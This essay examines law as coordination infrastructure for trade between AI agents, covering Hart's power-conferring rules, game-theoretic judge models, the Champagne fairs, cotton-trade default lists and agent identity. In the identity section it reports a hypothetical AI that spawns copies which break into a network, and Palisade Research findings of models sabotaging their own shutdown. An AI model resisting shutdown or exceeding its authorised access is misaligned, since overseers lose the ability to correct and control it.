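# Law as coordination infrastructure in economies of AI agents

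## Law that enables and law that restrains

Law as coordination infrastructure is the idea that legal rules, besides forbidding and punishing, let people deal with one another in ways that would otherwise be impossible or very risky, such as owning land, making a promise that a court will enforce, or forming a company. Legal scholars and economists have begun to ask whether AI agents need something similar. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, including transactions, with little human direction.

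Suppose a furniture maker tells its AI agent to buy 4,000 drawer hinges by the end of the month for no more than £2 each. The agent writes to several wholesalers, and another AI agent replies for one of them. The two agents negotiate price and delivery, agree on £1.85 per hinge, and complete the order for £7,400. Nobody at either firm has read the messages. Each firm is a principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts.

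Most of what makes this exchange a sale lies outside the messages. The furniture maker has to know which company it is dealing with. The wholesaler has to own the hinges, or the buyer may have to give them up to the real owner. The agreed price has to bind both firms, even if a cheaper offer turns up an hour later. The two programs need a common message format because different companies probably built them, and without one an order for 4,000 single hinges may arrive as 4,000 boxes. If the hinges come bent, the buyer needs somewhere to complain. Human buyers rely for all this on institutions such as company registers, courts and marketplaces. Institutions are lasting sets of rules and roles that shape how agents, human or artificial, deal with one another.

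### Duties and powers

The standard account of law's enabling side comes from *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961) by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart was arguing against the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who treated all law as orders backed by threats. Austin's model fits theft quite well, because a thief breaks a duty that applied whether he liked it or not, and the state punishes him for it.

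Enabling law consists of legal rules that give people a means to achieve something, such as a binding contract, instead of forbidding conduct. The Wills Act of 1837, for example, requires two witnesses to a will. If a woman in England gets only one neighbour to sign, she has committed no offence and won't be fined, but the document has no legal effect. Hart called rules of this kind power-conferring. They let someone change legal relations by following a set form, and failing to follow it makes the act invalid rather than punishable. He paraphrased them as "If you wish to do this, this is the way to do it." Such rules settle who may use the power (an adult of sound mind, for instance), what form the act must take, and what sorts of arrangement people may create with it.

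A defender of Austin can answer that invalidity is itself a sanction. Someone who relies on a promise and then learns that it was never legally binding suffers a loss, and the prospect of that loss pushes people to follow the required form, much as the prospect of prison deters them from stealing. On this view, invalidity and punishment differ only in degree.

Hart gave one minor and two more serious replies to the claim that invalidity is a punishment. The minor one is that invalidity often doesn't hurt the person who failed to follow the rule. A teenager sued on a contract, for example, may be delighted to learn that it is void. The second is that a criminal penalty is meant to discourage the conduct it attaches to, whereas the law withholds recognition from informal promises without aiming to discourage people from making them. Calling that a punishment is like thinking that the scoring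 rules of football exist to eliminate every kick that misses the goal. The third reply is logical. The law of theft would still contain an intelligible rule, "do not steal", if its penalty were removed, but nothing would remain of the rule that a will needs witnesses if a will without them were equally valid.

That last argument seems decisive. Matthew Kramer points out in *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences* (2023) that the argument about discouragement is weaker than Hart made it. Contract law requires the parties to be of age and of sound mind partly to deter people from exploiting children and the confused, and in those cases invalidity deters much as a sanction would. Similarly, a legislature that wanted firms to supervise their AI purchasing agents could declare unsupervised purchases void without fining anyone.

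Hart also considered a subtler attempt to reduce all law to coercion, which he associated with the jurist Hans Kelsen. On this theory, the rule about witnesses is only a fragment of a longer instruction to officials to apply a penalty if there is a properly witnessed will and the executor refuses to pay the legacies. Any enabling rule can be rewritten this way, but Hart objected that the rewriting hides what people use the rule for. To the person making the will or the contract, the power turns a mere bearer of duties into what he called "a private legislator". He did accept that powers and duties belong together, since exercising a power usually creates a duty, as when the hinge contract obliges the wholesaler to deliver.

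### Two problems that rules solve differently

Why would traders need rules at all, if both sides want the deal? Game theory separates two difficulties that are easy to run together.

In a coordination game, each party does best by matching what the others do, so the difficulty is choosing the same option. The buyer and seller in the hinge order face this problem when they choose a message format. Each cell in the table below gives the buyer's payoff first and the seller's second, in arbitrary units.

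| | Seller uses format A | Seller uses format B |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer uses format A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Buyer uses format B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose a buyer and a seller each gain 2 units if they use the same format and nothing if they don't. Neither has any reason to trick the other. If the buyer thinks the seller will use format A with probability *p*, then A is worth 2*p* to the buyer and B is worth 2(1 − *p*). If the buyer has no idea which format the seller will use, *p* is 1/2 and each format is worth 1, half the possible gain. If somebody publishes the rule "orders use format A", and each side has seen it and knows the other has too, each expects the other to comply. *p* then rises towards 1, and complying is the best reply. The rule needs no penalty, because a party that ignores it when the other complies loses the 2 units.

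This holds even when the parties' interests partly conflict. Suppose matching on A pays the buyer 3 and the seller 2, while matching on B pays the buyer 2 and the seller 3, a version of the game known as the battle of the sexes. The seller would prefer a rule that selects B, but if the seller thinks the buyer is more than 60% likely to use A, the seller does better by using A too.

A prisoner's dilemma is harder. Here each party gains by cheating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both were honest. Suppose that each firm must act before it can see what the other has done:

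| | Seller ships sound hinges | Seller ships rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Buyer withholds payment** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the seller is honest, the buyer gets 5 by withholding payment and 3 by paying. If the seller cheats, the buyer gets 1 by withholding and 0 by paying. The buyer therefore does better by cheating in either case. The seller faces the same payoffs, so both cheat and get 1 when they could have had 3. Publishing a rule that promises must be kept does not change these payoffs, so something has to lower the payoff from cheating. If a cheater expects to be caught with probability *q* and then to lose an amount *L*, honesty becomes the better choice against either kind of partner once *qL* is greater than 2. If cheaters are caught half the time, *L* must be greater than 4.

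The loss that deters cheating can come from lost future business instead of the state, as it did for merchants long before modern regulators existed. Software may offer another way to sustain cooperation. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey chapter by the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh, notes that AI agents might be able to read each other's source code before they act. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this can make cooperation stable even in a prisoner's dilemma played once. A program can be written to cooperate if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise to cheat. Two copies get 3 each, and a firm that secretly alters its copy gets 1. Commercial agents are poor candidates for this at present because their developers keep the leading models secret, and nobody can reliably predict from a large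 neural network's inner workings what it will do.

Duties and powers can each deal with both cheating and coordination. The rule about which side of the road to drive on is a duty backed by a fine, but it mainly solves a coordination problem. Contract law deals with both problems. Its rules on offer and acceptance establish when two strangers have a deal, and its remedies give them a reason to perform it.

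Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Akata and colleagues, published in 2025, in which large language models cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but failed to coordinate in the battle of the sexes. If this held generally, agents would most need help with coordination, the problem that a public rule solves most easily. The evidence is thin, though, because repeated play gives agents a reason to cooperate that one-off trade lacks, and Hadfield and Koh warn that findings on one generation of models may not carry over to the next.

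### Infrastructure, or limits and liability

The claim that AI governance has neglected the enabling side of law is mainly Hadfield's, and she developed the underlying idea well before AI agents existed. *Legal Infrastructure and the New Economy* (Hadfield, 2012) defined legal infrastructure as the legal resources that people, organisations and regulators can use to govern their relationships. These include statutes, court decisions, contract templates, court procedures and lawyers' shared sense of what is risky. Her evidence included interviews with company lawyers. Google's general counsel told her that in ten years no dispute had depended on the exact wording of a non-disclosure agreement, yet lawyers still spent a lot of time arguing over it. Mozilla's general counsel wondered why there were no standards for the routine legal parts of a deal. Much of this looks like a coordination game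 in which no one has published a rule for the parties to follow.

Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that most effort in AI governance goes into the substance of rules, meaning which limits to place on developing and using AI. She wants more attention to the institutions and procedures that generate rules and put them into effect, including public registers of AI agents. This is a wider idea than Hart's power-conferring rule. Her registers would be compulsory, with penalties for commercial buyers who fail to check them. These restraints are meant to make transactions possible, since a supplier who hasn't been paid has to know whom to sue.

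Hadfield and Koh extend the argument to trade between AI agents. They write that voluntary exchange presupposes property, contract and agency law (the law of acting on someone else's behalf), which people built for people. They expect that AI agents will need digital institutions to structure their transactions and settle their disputes. They have in mind agents much more independent than a shopping assistant, and borrow a test from Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder of DeepMind, in which an AI system must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. Such a system might sign supply contracts, rent warehouse space and hire people. Hadfield calls it glib to say that the contracting party is the user who started the system, because the warehouse owner may have no way to find out who that user is.

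This argument is mostly an analogy. Human markets needed such institutions, so markets of AI agents probably will too. Hadfield and Koh present the matter as a set of open questions for economists and do not measure how much trade the missing institutions have prevented.

Many lawmakers and businesses treat law for AI as chiefly a matter of limits and liability. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that is told to find the lowest price and could agree with other buyers' agents not to pay suppliers more than a set amount. The agents would have coordinated successfully, serving their principals at the suppliers' expense, and better enabling rules would only have made this easier. A more general argument for this view is that contract law, company law and courts already exist, and a firm that orders through software is still a firm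 placing an order, so the new problem is the harm the software may do.

How well existing law handles an agent's transaction depends largely on how directly the user is involved. Hadfield concedes that the agents on sale in mid-2025 could not complete a purchase until the user had typed in a name and card details. Under existing law, there is little difficulty in establishing who bought what in such a sale. This becomes harder as agents move towards Suleyman's test, and liability weakens too, because a rule that makes the user pay is of little use to a supplier who cannot identify the user.

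### How far agents trade in late 2026

AI agents still account for little of the economy's trade, but their activity is growing fast. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That is roughly 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe handled over the same days a year earlier. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from the fraud-screening company Forter, shows 197 times as many agent orders in Forter's network as in the 2025 peak season. The share could still be this small after such growth if agents placed almost no orders in 2025. In the week of 23 November, one in five agent orders there went through a commerce protocol, a published set of message formats and steps that lets independently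 built systems work together.

Shoppers are wary of letting AI complete their purchases. In survey figures given by Wahba (2026) in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 54% of adults had used AI for some shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them.

Firms seem readier. Companies already use agents to negotiate supplier contracts and process purchases, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), and are still working out how much authority to give them. Deals with an AI agent on both sides, like the one over the hinges, remain rare enough to make news. In late November, Осипов (2026) reported in *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку* that a cross-border deal between an agent from Russia and one from India had been announced at a Moscow conference as the first of its kind in Russia.

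The best-documented case is *Project Deal*, a small classified-ads market that the AI company Anthropic set up among employees in its San Francisco office, with AI agents acting for both buyers and sellers. In one week the agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*.

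## How judges without police can sustain honest trade

The people behind the agents in Project Deal were colleagues, so a seller who cheated would have been easy to find. Most markets lack that safeguard. If the hinge wholesaler is in another country, it can ship rejects, keep the £7,400 and never deal with the furniture maker again. A judgment from an English court may do the furniture maker little good. Medieval merchants had a similar problem, because a town's officials had no power over a trader who had gone home.

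Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, used game theory to work out how such merchants could have kept one another honest. In their model, a judge with no power to make anyone pay can keep traders honest if the judge records who hasn't paid and traders consult the record before they deal.

### Strangers who never meet twice

Each trade in the model is a prisoner's dilemma. If both traders are honest, each earns a profit of 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets *a*, which is more than 1, and the victim loses *b*. If both cheat, each earns 0, the same as if they hadn't traded.

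| | Seller is honest | Seller cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer is honest** | 1, 1 | −*b*, *a* |
| **Buyer cheats** | *a*, −*b* | 0, 0 |

In a single trade, both sides cheat. If the same two traders keep meeting, each can punish the other's cheating next time, and whether they trade honestly depends on how much they care about later trades. Economists measure this with a discount factor, *d*, between 0 and 1. If *d* is 0.8, a profit of 1 on the next trade is worth 0.8 today. Traders who deal often have a *d* close to 1, because they don't wait long for the next profit.

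The same pair needn't meet again if news travels. Suppose all traders know how their next partner behaved last time, and they follow a rule of cheating anyone who has just cheated, after which the offender is back in good standing. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, a cheat gains 2 more than an honest trader today. At the next trade the cheat loses 2 instead of earning 1, a difference of 3. Honesty therefore pays if 3*d* is at least 2, which means a *d* of at least two thirds. (The offender must also prefer taking the punishment to dodging it, and with these numbers that gives the same threshold.)

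Milgrom and colleagues then consider a market where traders can't learn about each other's past conduct. They borrow a model from the economist Robert Townsend in which two endless lines of traders move past each other in opposite directions. Each trader deals with each person who comes by and never meets that person again. Traders know only what happened in their own deals, and word of a trader's conduct can never reach anyone that trader has yet to meet. Because nothing a trader does today can change how later partners behave, each deal is a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and everyone cheats every time, however patient they are.

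The result depends partly on this extreme arrangement. Another economist, Michihiro Kandori, found other ways of pairing traders under which honesty can survive even if nobody knows anyone else's history, though a minor disturbance is enough to end it.

### A judge who only keeps records

Telling every trader about every deal would restore honest trade, at great expense in a large community. Milgrom and colleagues propose something cheaper, a judge who hears disputes and keeps a list of unpaid judgments. Each trade now has six stages:

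1. Before dealing, each trader may ask the judge whether the partner has any unpaid judgments. A query costs *Q*.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim of cheating may appeal to the judge at a cost of *C*, but only after having made a query in stage 1.
4. The judge, who always discovers the truth, awards an honest victim damages of *J*.
5. The loser pays or refuses. Refusing costs nothing at the time. Paying costs the loser *f*(*J*), which is at least as much as *J* because some value may disappear on the way, for example if the loser has to sell land or send money a long distance.
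6. The judge adds any unpaid judgment to the permanent record.

The traders follow a simple rule. Those with clean records make a query, and they deal honestly if both have queried and both records are clean. Otherwise they cheat, which here stands for refusing to deal. Victims appeal, and losers pay unless they already have another unpaid judgment. Nobody can do better by breaking this rule while everyone else keeps it, as long as

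(1 − *Q*)*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ the larger of *a* − 1 and *f*(*C*).

The left-hand side is what a trader loses by refusing to pay a judgment. Someone with an unpaid judgment never finds an honest partner again. Each honest trade is worth 1 − *Q* after the cost of the query, so all later trades are together worth (1 − *Q*)(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) today, or (1 − *Q*)*d*/(1 − *d*). If paying the judgment costs no more than this, the loser pays without being forced to.

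The judgment must also be large enough to deter cheating. A cheat gets *a* instead of 1 and then pays *f*(*J*), so *f*(*J*) must be at least *a* − 1. The judgment must also make complaining worthwhile. A victim won't spend *C* to recover less than *C*, so *f*(*J*) must be at least *f*(*C*). If victims don't complain, cheating goes unrecorded and cheats keep their good reputations.

A trader who pays *Q* to check the record helps deter cheating against everybody else, but most people would happily leave that job to others. Milgrom and colleagues solve this by giving the right to appeal only to traders who query. A partner can see whether a trader has queried, and will cheat one who hasn't.

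Suppose an honest trade earns 1, cheating earns 3, a query costs *Q* = 0.5, an appeal costs *C* = 1, *d* is 0.8, and half of any transfer is lost, so an award of *J* costs the loser *f*(*J*) = 2*J*. The loser will pay at most what all later trades are worth, which is 0.5 × 0.8/0.2 = 2. To deter cheating, the judgment must cost the loser at least the extra gain, 3 − 1 = 2. It must also cost the loser at least *f*(*C*) = 2 × 1 = 2 for the victim to recover the cost of the appeal. The award must therefore be exactly 1, and honest trade only just survives. If *d* fell to 0.75, later trades would be worth only 1.5, and no judgment large enough to deter cheating would be small enough for the loser to pay.

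Milgrom and colleagues list the penalty for this case as *J* = 2 in a table of sample values. The numbers fit only if that 2 is *f*(*J*), the cost to the loser. If the victim received 2, the loser would have to give up 4 to stay in a business worth 2, and would refuse.

Other cases in the table are more extreme. With a *d* of 0.9, honest trade survives even if cheating is seven times as profitable as honesty, an appeal costs three times the profit of an honest trade, and a query costs a third of that profit. Appeals can be this expensive because nobody cheats as long as everyone follows the rule, so there are no appeals or damages to pay for. The only running cost is the query cost, *Q*, which can still be substantial. In the worked case, it takes half of all profits.

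Milgrom and colleagues conclude that merchants don't need to check each other's records when a government can seize a debtor's goods. They suggest that honest trade was possible before state courts, which eventually replaced private ones because they made such trade cheaper.

The judge also passes on very little information. Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, considers this the original paper's main result. A trader who cheated and then paid the judgment has the same clean record as one who never cheated. A blockchain, a ledger of transactions kept jointly by many computers, can show a trader's entire history, which Almendares thinks is far more than honest trade requires. A ledger of payments also doesn't show whether the goods were sound, which the judge decides.

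All this assumes an honest judge. Milgrom and colleagues examine one kind of corruption, in which the judge threatens to report a false unpaid judgment unless a trader pays a bribe. Traders who expect one payment to lead to endless further demands will refuse and sit out a single trade, so the threat only loses the judge a fee. This protection works if *a* is no more than 1 + (1 − *Q*)(2*d* − 1)/(1 − *d*). In the worked case the limit is 2.5 and *a* is 3, so the protection fails. A trader in that case would rather pay a bribe of less than 0.5, cheat the next partner and leave the market. Milgrom and colleagues think it is even harder to stop a judge from taking money to hide a real cheat's record, and they don't solve that problem.

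### Buyers who disagree about what counts as cheating

Everyone in the 1990 model agrees on what cheating is. Real buyers often don't. If the hinges arrive two days late, a furniture maker with an idle assembly line will call it a breach, while one with a full storeroom may hardly notice. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, build a model around this disagreement. (Weingast is one of the three authors of the earlier model.)

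The model has one seller and two buyers, A and B, who pay in advance. The seller sometimes has a chance to save the cost of proper performance by taking a shortcut. Each buyer has their own idea of which shortcuts are wrong, and nobody else can work out what it is. No court has the power to punish, so a buyer can only respond by not buying for one period.

Suppose the price is 10, proper performance costs the seller 5, and *d* is again 0.8. The seller earns 5 on each sale, so losing a sale in the next period costs 4 in today's terms. Skipping proper performance saves 5, which is more than the 4 the seller loses if only the wronged buyer boycotts but less than the 8 it loses if both buyers do. More generally, with a price of *P*, one boycotter is too few to deter the seller and two are enough when the saving lies between *dP*/(1 + *d*) and 2*dP*/(1 + 2*d*), or between about 4.4 and 6.2 in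 this example.

B must therefore be willing to punish a wrong done to A, but B doesn't know what A considers wrong, and boycotting means giving up a purchase that B would still find worth making. In the judge model, by contrast, traders lost nothing by refusing to deal with a cheat, since the cheat was going to cheat again anyway.

Hadfield and Weingast's solution is a public system for classifying deliveries as wrongful or not. A common-law court, a merchants' guild or village elders could provide it. The institution enforces nothing, but everyone can consult it and work out how it would classify a given delivery.

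Whether buyers will act on the public system's verdicts depends on how well those verdicts match their own views. Suppose each buyer pays 10 for goods worth 15 to them, and in one period out of five the seller has a chance to make a delivery the buyer would find worthless. If nothing deters the seller, a purchase is worth 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2 on average. If the threat of a joint boycott prevented every wrong, it would be worth 5. If the threat prevents only the wrongs that the public system condemns, a purchase is worth 2 + 3*r*, where *r* is the share of wrongs, as the buyer sees them, that the system also condemns.

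Suppose A stops buying after a bad delivery and announces which classification it is relying on. If B joins the boycott, it gives up one purchase worth 2 but gains 3*r* in every later period, which is worth 12*r* today, so B joins if *r* is at least one sixth. A's decision is harder because it must boycott for two periods, the first alone, without knowing whether B will follow. If A thinks there is an even chance that B will follow, it starts the boycott only if *r* is at least three quarters.

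Once the arrangement is running, each buyer has a selfish reason to keep punishing the seller for wrongs done to the other buyer. A buyer who sat out a boycott would show that the classification no longer suited it. The other buyer would then stop boycotting too, and the seller would go back to cutting corners.

Hadfield and Weingast argue that a classification can do this work only if it has several features that philosophers such as Lon Fuller and Joseph Raz associate with law:

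- **Generality.** If the rules covered only A's complaints, *r* would be zero for B, and B would stay out. Rules in general terms also have a better chance of fitting a buyer whom the rule-makers have never met.
- **Stability.** B gives up a purchase now for protection later, so today's classifications have to be a guide to future ones.
- **Openness.** Outsiders can't guess what a buyer needs, so buyers must have a way to bring their own view of a wrong into the public reasoning.
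- **Impersonality.** If the answer depended on one person's private reasoning, neither the buyers nor the seller could predict what would set off a boycott.

The rules need only be general enough to cover the buyers the boycott requires. If A and B can deter the seller by themselves, the rules can ignore a third buyer. Hadfield and Weingast give the example of two members of an elite whose rules offer nothing to a peasant.

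Truth on the Market's *What is Law?*, a short review of the article, calls the argument an existence proof rather than an empirical prediction. The argument shows that a legal order without central enforcement is possible, but not how one would come about. Hadfield and Weingast don't explain how buyers settle on a classification, and if A doubts that B will follow, the first boycott never happens. They also set aside buyers who make false complaints to extract money from the seller. That is a large omission for trade between AI agents, because a program could file complaints in bulk.

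### The courts at the Champagne fairs

Milgrom and colleagues took much of their inspiration from the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the thirteenth century. Six fairs a year rotated among four towns. Hadfield and Weingast likewise list medieval merchant law among their examples of legal order without central enforcement. But the economic historians Edwards and Ogilvie re-examined the evidence in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (2011) and found no private judges at the fairs.

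Merchants at the Champagne fairs had many public courts to turn to. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and from the 1170s they also appointed officials called fair-wardens. By the 1220s the wardens were holding court throughout each fair, where merchants could register contracts and bring complaints against debtors. By the 1260s they could fine and jail debtors and confiscate their goods. Anyone unhappy with a warden's decision could appeal to a higher court, as the city of Milan did in 1296. Town and church courts competed for the same business. One priory had jurisdiction over the first seven days of the autumn fair at Provins, and its court was so popular with merchants that it customarily sat until midnight on the seventh day. There is no sign of a private legal code written by merchants. In medieval documents, "law merchant" usually refers to rules of procedure for settling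 disputes quickly.

This is strong evidence against the 1990 paper as history, though the two sides are closer than they appear. Milgrom and colleagues had already written that the fairs jailed cheats who were still on the premises, and that a local lord could appoint the judges. They wanted to explain why a merchant who had already left would pay. For the years before 1260, Edwards and Ogilvie tentatively give an answer much like the model's. They suggest that a debtor could avoid the courts only by staying away for good from the best market in Europe, and that most merchants would have lost more by doing so than by paying the debt.

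After 1260 the wardens could also write to the authorities wherever the debtor was. If at least three letters brought no result, they could threaten to ban all merchants under that jurisdiction from the fairs. In 1299–1300 they threatened London's merchants with a ban because the mayor would not arrest a Florentine over a debt of 1,600 livres. The procedure was slow and often failed. In one case the London authorities put the wardens off for seven years. Still, even courts with jails fell back on exclusion from the market when a debtor was out of reach.

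The fairs' decline illustrates a danger the judge model largely leaves out, that a ruler strong enough to collect merchants' debts is also strong enough to rob them. Tax revenue from five of the six fairs rose from about 5,800 livres around 1275 to almost 8,400 in 1296, then fell to about 3,300 by 1298–9. Edwards and Ogilvie blame the French crown. In January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods for the king's benefit. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that the fairs prospered while the authorities protected all merchants alike and declined once protection became a privilege for some. This fits Hadfield and Weingast's emphasis on general rules, although the merchants who lost protection at Champagne traded elsewhere instead of organising a boycott.

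The mathematics of both models is unaffected. The judge model still partly explains why distant debtors paid, but it has lost its best-known example of private judges at work. Hadfield and Weingast lose some support from medieval merchant law but keep their other cases, such as medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California, which Edwards and Ogilvie don't discuss.

Historians still disagree about how far private enforcement can go. In *The Maghribi traders*, a reply to Edwards and Ogilvie about a different group of medieval merchants, Avner Greif argues that institutions without state coercion can support sophisticated trade. Sachs (2002) criticised lawyers who wanted to model a universal law of the internet on the medieval law merchant, which he considered a flawed precedent. Anyone who offers the fairs as a precedent for AI agents is open to the same criticism.

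### A list of unpaid awards in the cotton trade

The International Cotton Association (ICA) is a closer match today to the record-keeping judge. It publishes the names of firms that have failed to honour arbitration awards on contracts made under its rules. The first part of ICA's *List of Unfulfilled Awards Part One & Two* (2026) listed 654 firms in May, after 21 additions and 16 removals since January. Under ICA's *Bylaw 416*, members may deal with a listed firm only to complete earlier contracts, to recover money under a settlement or to settle an award.

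If the conditions of the judge model always held, this list would be empty, because every loser would pay. Its 654 names show that the threat often fails, but not how often it works, since firms that paid promptly never appear. The cotton market in 2011 suggests why it fails. According to Farm Progress' *ICA moves against cotton contract defaulters*, cotton rose to $2.27 a pound that March, and mills abroad signed contracts for fear of shortages, then defaulted in record numbers when prices fell. The defaults cost American exporters nearly $1 billion. In the model's terms, *a* had jumped, so a mill that could buy the same cotton far more cheaply elsewhere had more to gain from breaking its contract than it stood to lose in later trade.

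Many defaulters also evaded the list by buying under a new name or through other firms. The association responded with a second list, of firms with a proven link to a defaulter. According to ICA's announcement, members who trade with those firms have risked expulsion since June 2014. ICA's *LOUA 2 now available to all* explains that it later made this list public too, so that traders outside the association could avoid the same firms.

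### Which conditions AI agents could meet

Software can lower several of the costs in the judge model. A program can look up a record in a fraction of a second, so *Q* could be close to zero. *C* might also be small if the dispute depends on data that both sides hold. Electronic payments lose much less value in transfer than the sale of a medieval merchant's land. Agents can also trade many times a day, which pushes *d* towards 1.

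Frequent trade matters more than cheap queries. In the worked case, later trades were worth 2. Free queries alone would raise that to 4. If queries still cost half the profit but more frequent trade raised *d* from 0.8 to 0.99, later trades would be worth 49.5, and a trader would pay a very large judgment to stay in the market. Merchants who met at six fairs a year had a much weaker incentive to pay. The stronger incentive depends on enough agents using the same record.

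Agents might also find it easier to agree on what counts as cheating if many of them run on the same few models and read contracts the same way. But *r* measures agreement with the buyer, and the buyer is ultimately a person or a firm whose needs the agent may have misunderstood. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), which treats theories about human institutions as only a starting point, warns that nominally separate agents may share underlying models and systematic errors. A judge running on the same model as the two parties could overlook the same defect they did.

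Lasting identity is harder to provide. The left-hand side of the condition counts all future trade as lost, which is true only if a trader with an unpaid judgment can't come back under another name. If a new name costs less than *a* − 1, the threat fails however high *d* is. In the worked case, a new name would have to cost at least 2, twice the profit of an honest trade. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), which models AI agents that can switch identities, adds that a good reputation attracts larger orders and so gives its holder more to steal, an effect the judge model leaves out because it keeps *a* fixed.

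A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats would give it something to lose, though Gatta and colleagues note that deposits also make honest business more expensive. Without a deposit, the threat of exclusion has to deter the principal. A program set up for a single purchase and then deleted has no later trades to protect, so its *d* is zero. The firm behind it may plan to trade for decades, but an unpaid judgment will hurt the firm only if the record names both the firm and the program.

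## Who is answerable when an AI agent acts

Lists of unpaid judgments, credit limits and a reputation for shipping sound hinges all depend on lasting names, because they link what a trader did last year to whoever trades under that name today. Traders therefore need lasting names before property, contracts or courts can help them much.

Names work as lasting identifiers for humans because a debtor who changes her name is still only one person and can't be in two cities at once. Software has no such limit, since its owner can copy it, alter it, or delete it and start it again.

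### What counts as one agent

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of deciding who is answerable with a story set in 2030. A householder taps "yes" when Claude, Anthropic's AI model, offers to speed up the home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send cheap open-source agents to test nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door because one of these programs got into a defence contractor's network with a default password. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy of Claude that approved the connection.

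Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that a court might need to establish. Thin identity ties each action to a human principal, much as banks must find out who is behind an account. Thick identity singles out the agent itself, as a lasting unit that has fairly consistent goals and that a penalty could influence.

Thick identity is much harder to establish. If the furniture maker runs ten copies of its purchasing agent to haggle with ten wholesalers, they could be one buyer or ten. Over the next year, the developer may update the model and the firm may rewrite the agent's instructions until nothing of the first version is left. If the firm copies the agent with all its memories, both copies have an equal claim to the original's record, good or bad. Other agents exist for only a few seconds, or work in teams built from several companies' models. Inspecting the models' inner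 workings won't settle these questions.

Whether a penalty deters an AI agent depends on the agent's goals, because the penalty has to affect something the agent cares about. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a town that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as either gets her way, one can take the punishment while the other carries on, so the town has to punish both. Copies of an AI agent might resemble either pair. In 2025 Palisade Research tested models that sometimes sabotaged their own shutdown, and found they did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies, but one experiment on older models is a weak basis for deciding whom to punish.

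### The price of a clean name

In Milgrom and colleagues' model, each merchant keeps one name for life. Their paper does not include the extension below, which covers traders who can buy a new name.

Suppose that a trader who owes a judgment can buy a clean identity for *K* instead of paying. Refusing to pay then costs whichever is smaller, *K* or the value of all later trades, so the loser won't pay a judgment that costs more than *K*. The judgment must still cost at least the extra gain from cheating, so honest trade requires

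*K* ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ *a* − 1.

(As before, *f*(*J*) must also be at least *f*(*C*).)

Suppose a new name costs *K* = 2, checking records is free, and agents trade so often that *d* is 0.99. If each honest trade earns 1, later trades are worth 99. A trader with only one name would pay any judgment costing up to 99, but one who can replace the name would pay no more than 2. If cheating earns 3, the gain over honesty is 2, which equals the cost of a new name, so honest trade just survives. If cheating earns 4, a trader can repeatedly cheat, ignore the judgment and buy a new name, keeping 2 each time, twice what honesty earns.

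A market could make new names costly with an entry fee or a refundable bond, a deposit that goes to the victim if the agent cheats and won't pay. Suppose again that cheating earns 3, so the penalty must be worth at least 2. A bond returned one trade later must be slightly larger, 2/0.99 or about 2.02, because money is worth a little less later.

| | Entry fee of 2 | Refundable bond of 2.02 |
|---|---|---|
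| **Cost to an honest agent that trades once** | 2 | 0.02 |
| **Penalty for a cheat that returns under a new name** | 2 | at least 2 |
| **Penalty for a cheat that leaves for good** | 0 | 2 |
| **Money available to the victim** | none | up to 2.02 |

The entry fee works badly for an agent set up for a single purchase. An honest agent would pay more to enter than it could earn, and the fee doesn't deter a dishonest one, which has already spent the money and never needs another name. A bond deters the dishonest agent and costs an honest one almost nothing. This advantage shrinks for agents that stay, since a deposit that earns no interest and is never returned costs as much as a fee of the same size. Someone also has to hold the money and decide who forfeits it.

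*K* can also be high without anybody paying it. If every program's name can be traced to a person, an owner who starts a new program still owes the old debt, and *K* becomes the price of finding a new owner. Legal scholars disagree about who should be answerable for the program, and this matters most when nobody could have foreseen the loss. Suppose the furniture maker's agent, looking for a better price, sends a wholesaler's ordering system so many queries that it fails for a day, losing the wholesaler £50,000 in sales. Nobody told the agent to do this, and nobody at either firm or at the developer could reasonably have predicted it.

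### The agent as a tool

One view is that AI agents are tools, and that the people who make and use them are answerable for the results under existing law. Deborah DeMott defends this view in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). DeMott was the reporter for the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard statement of American agency law. Mik reviews the article in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026) and largely agrees with it.

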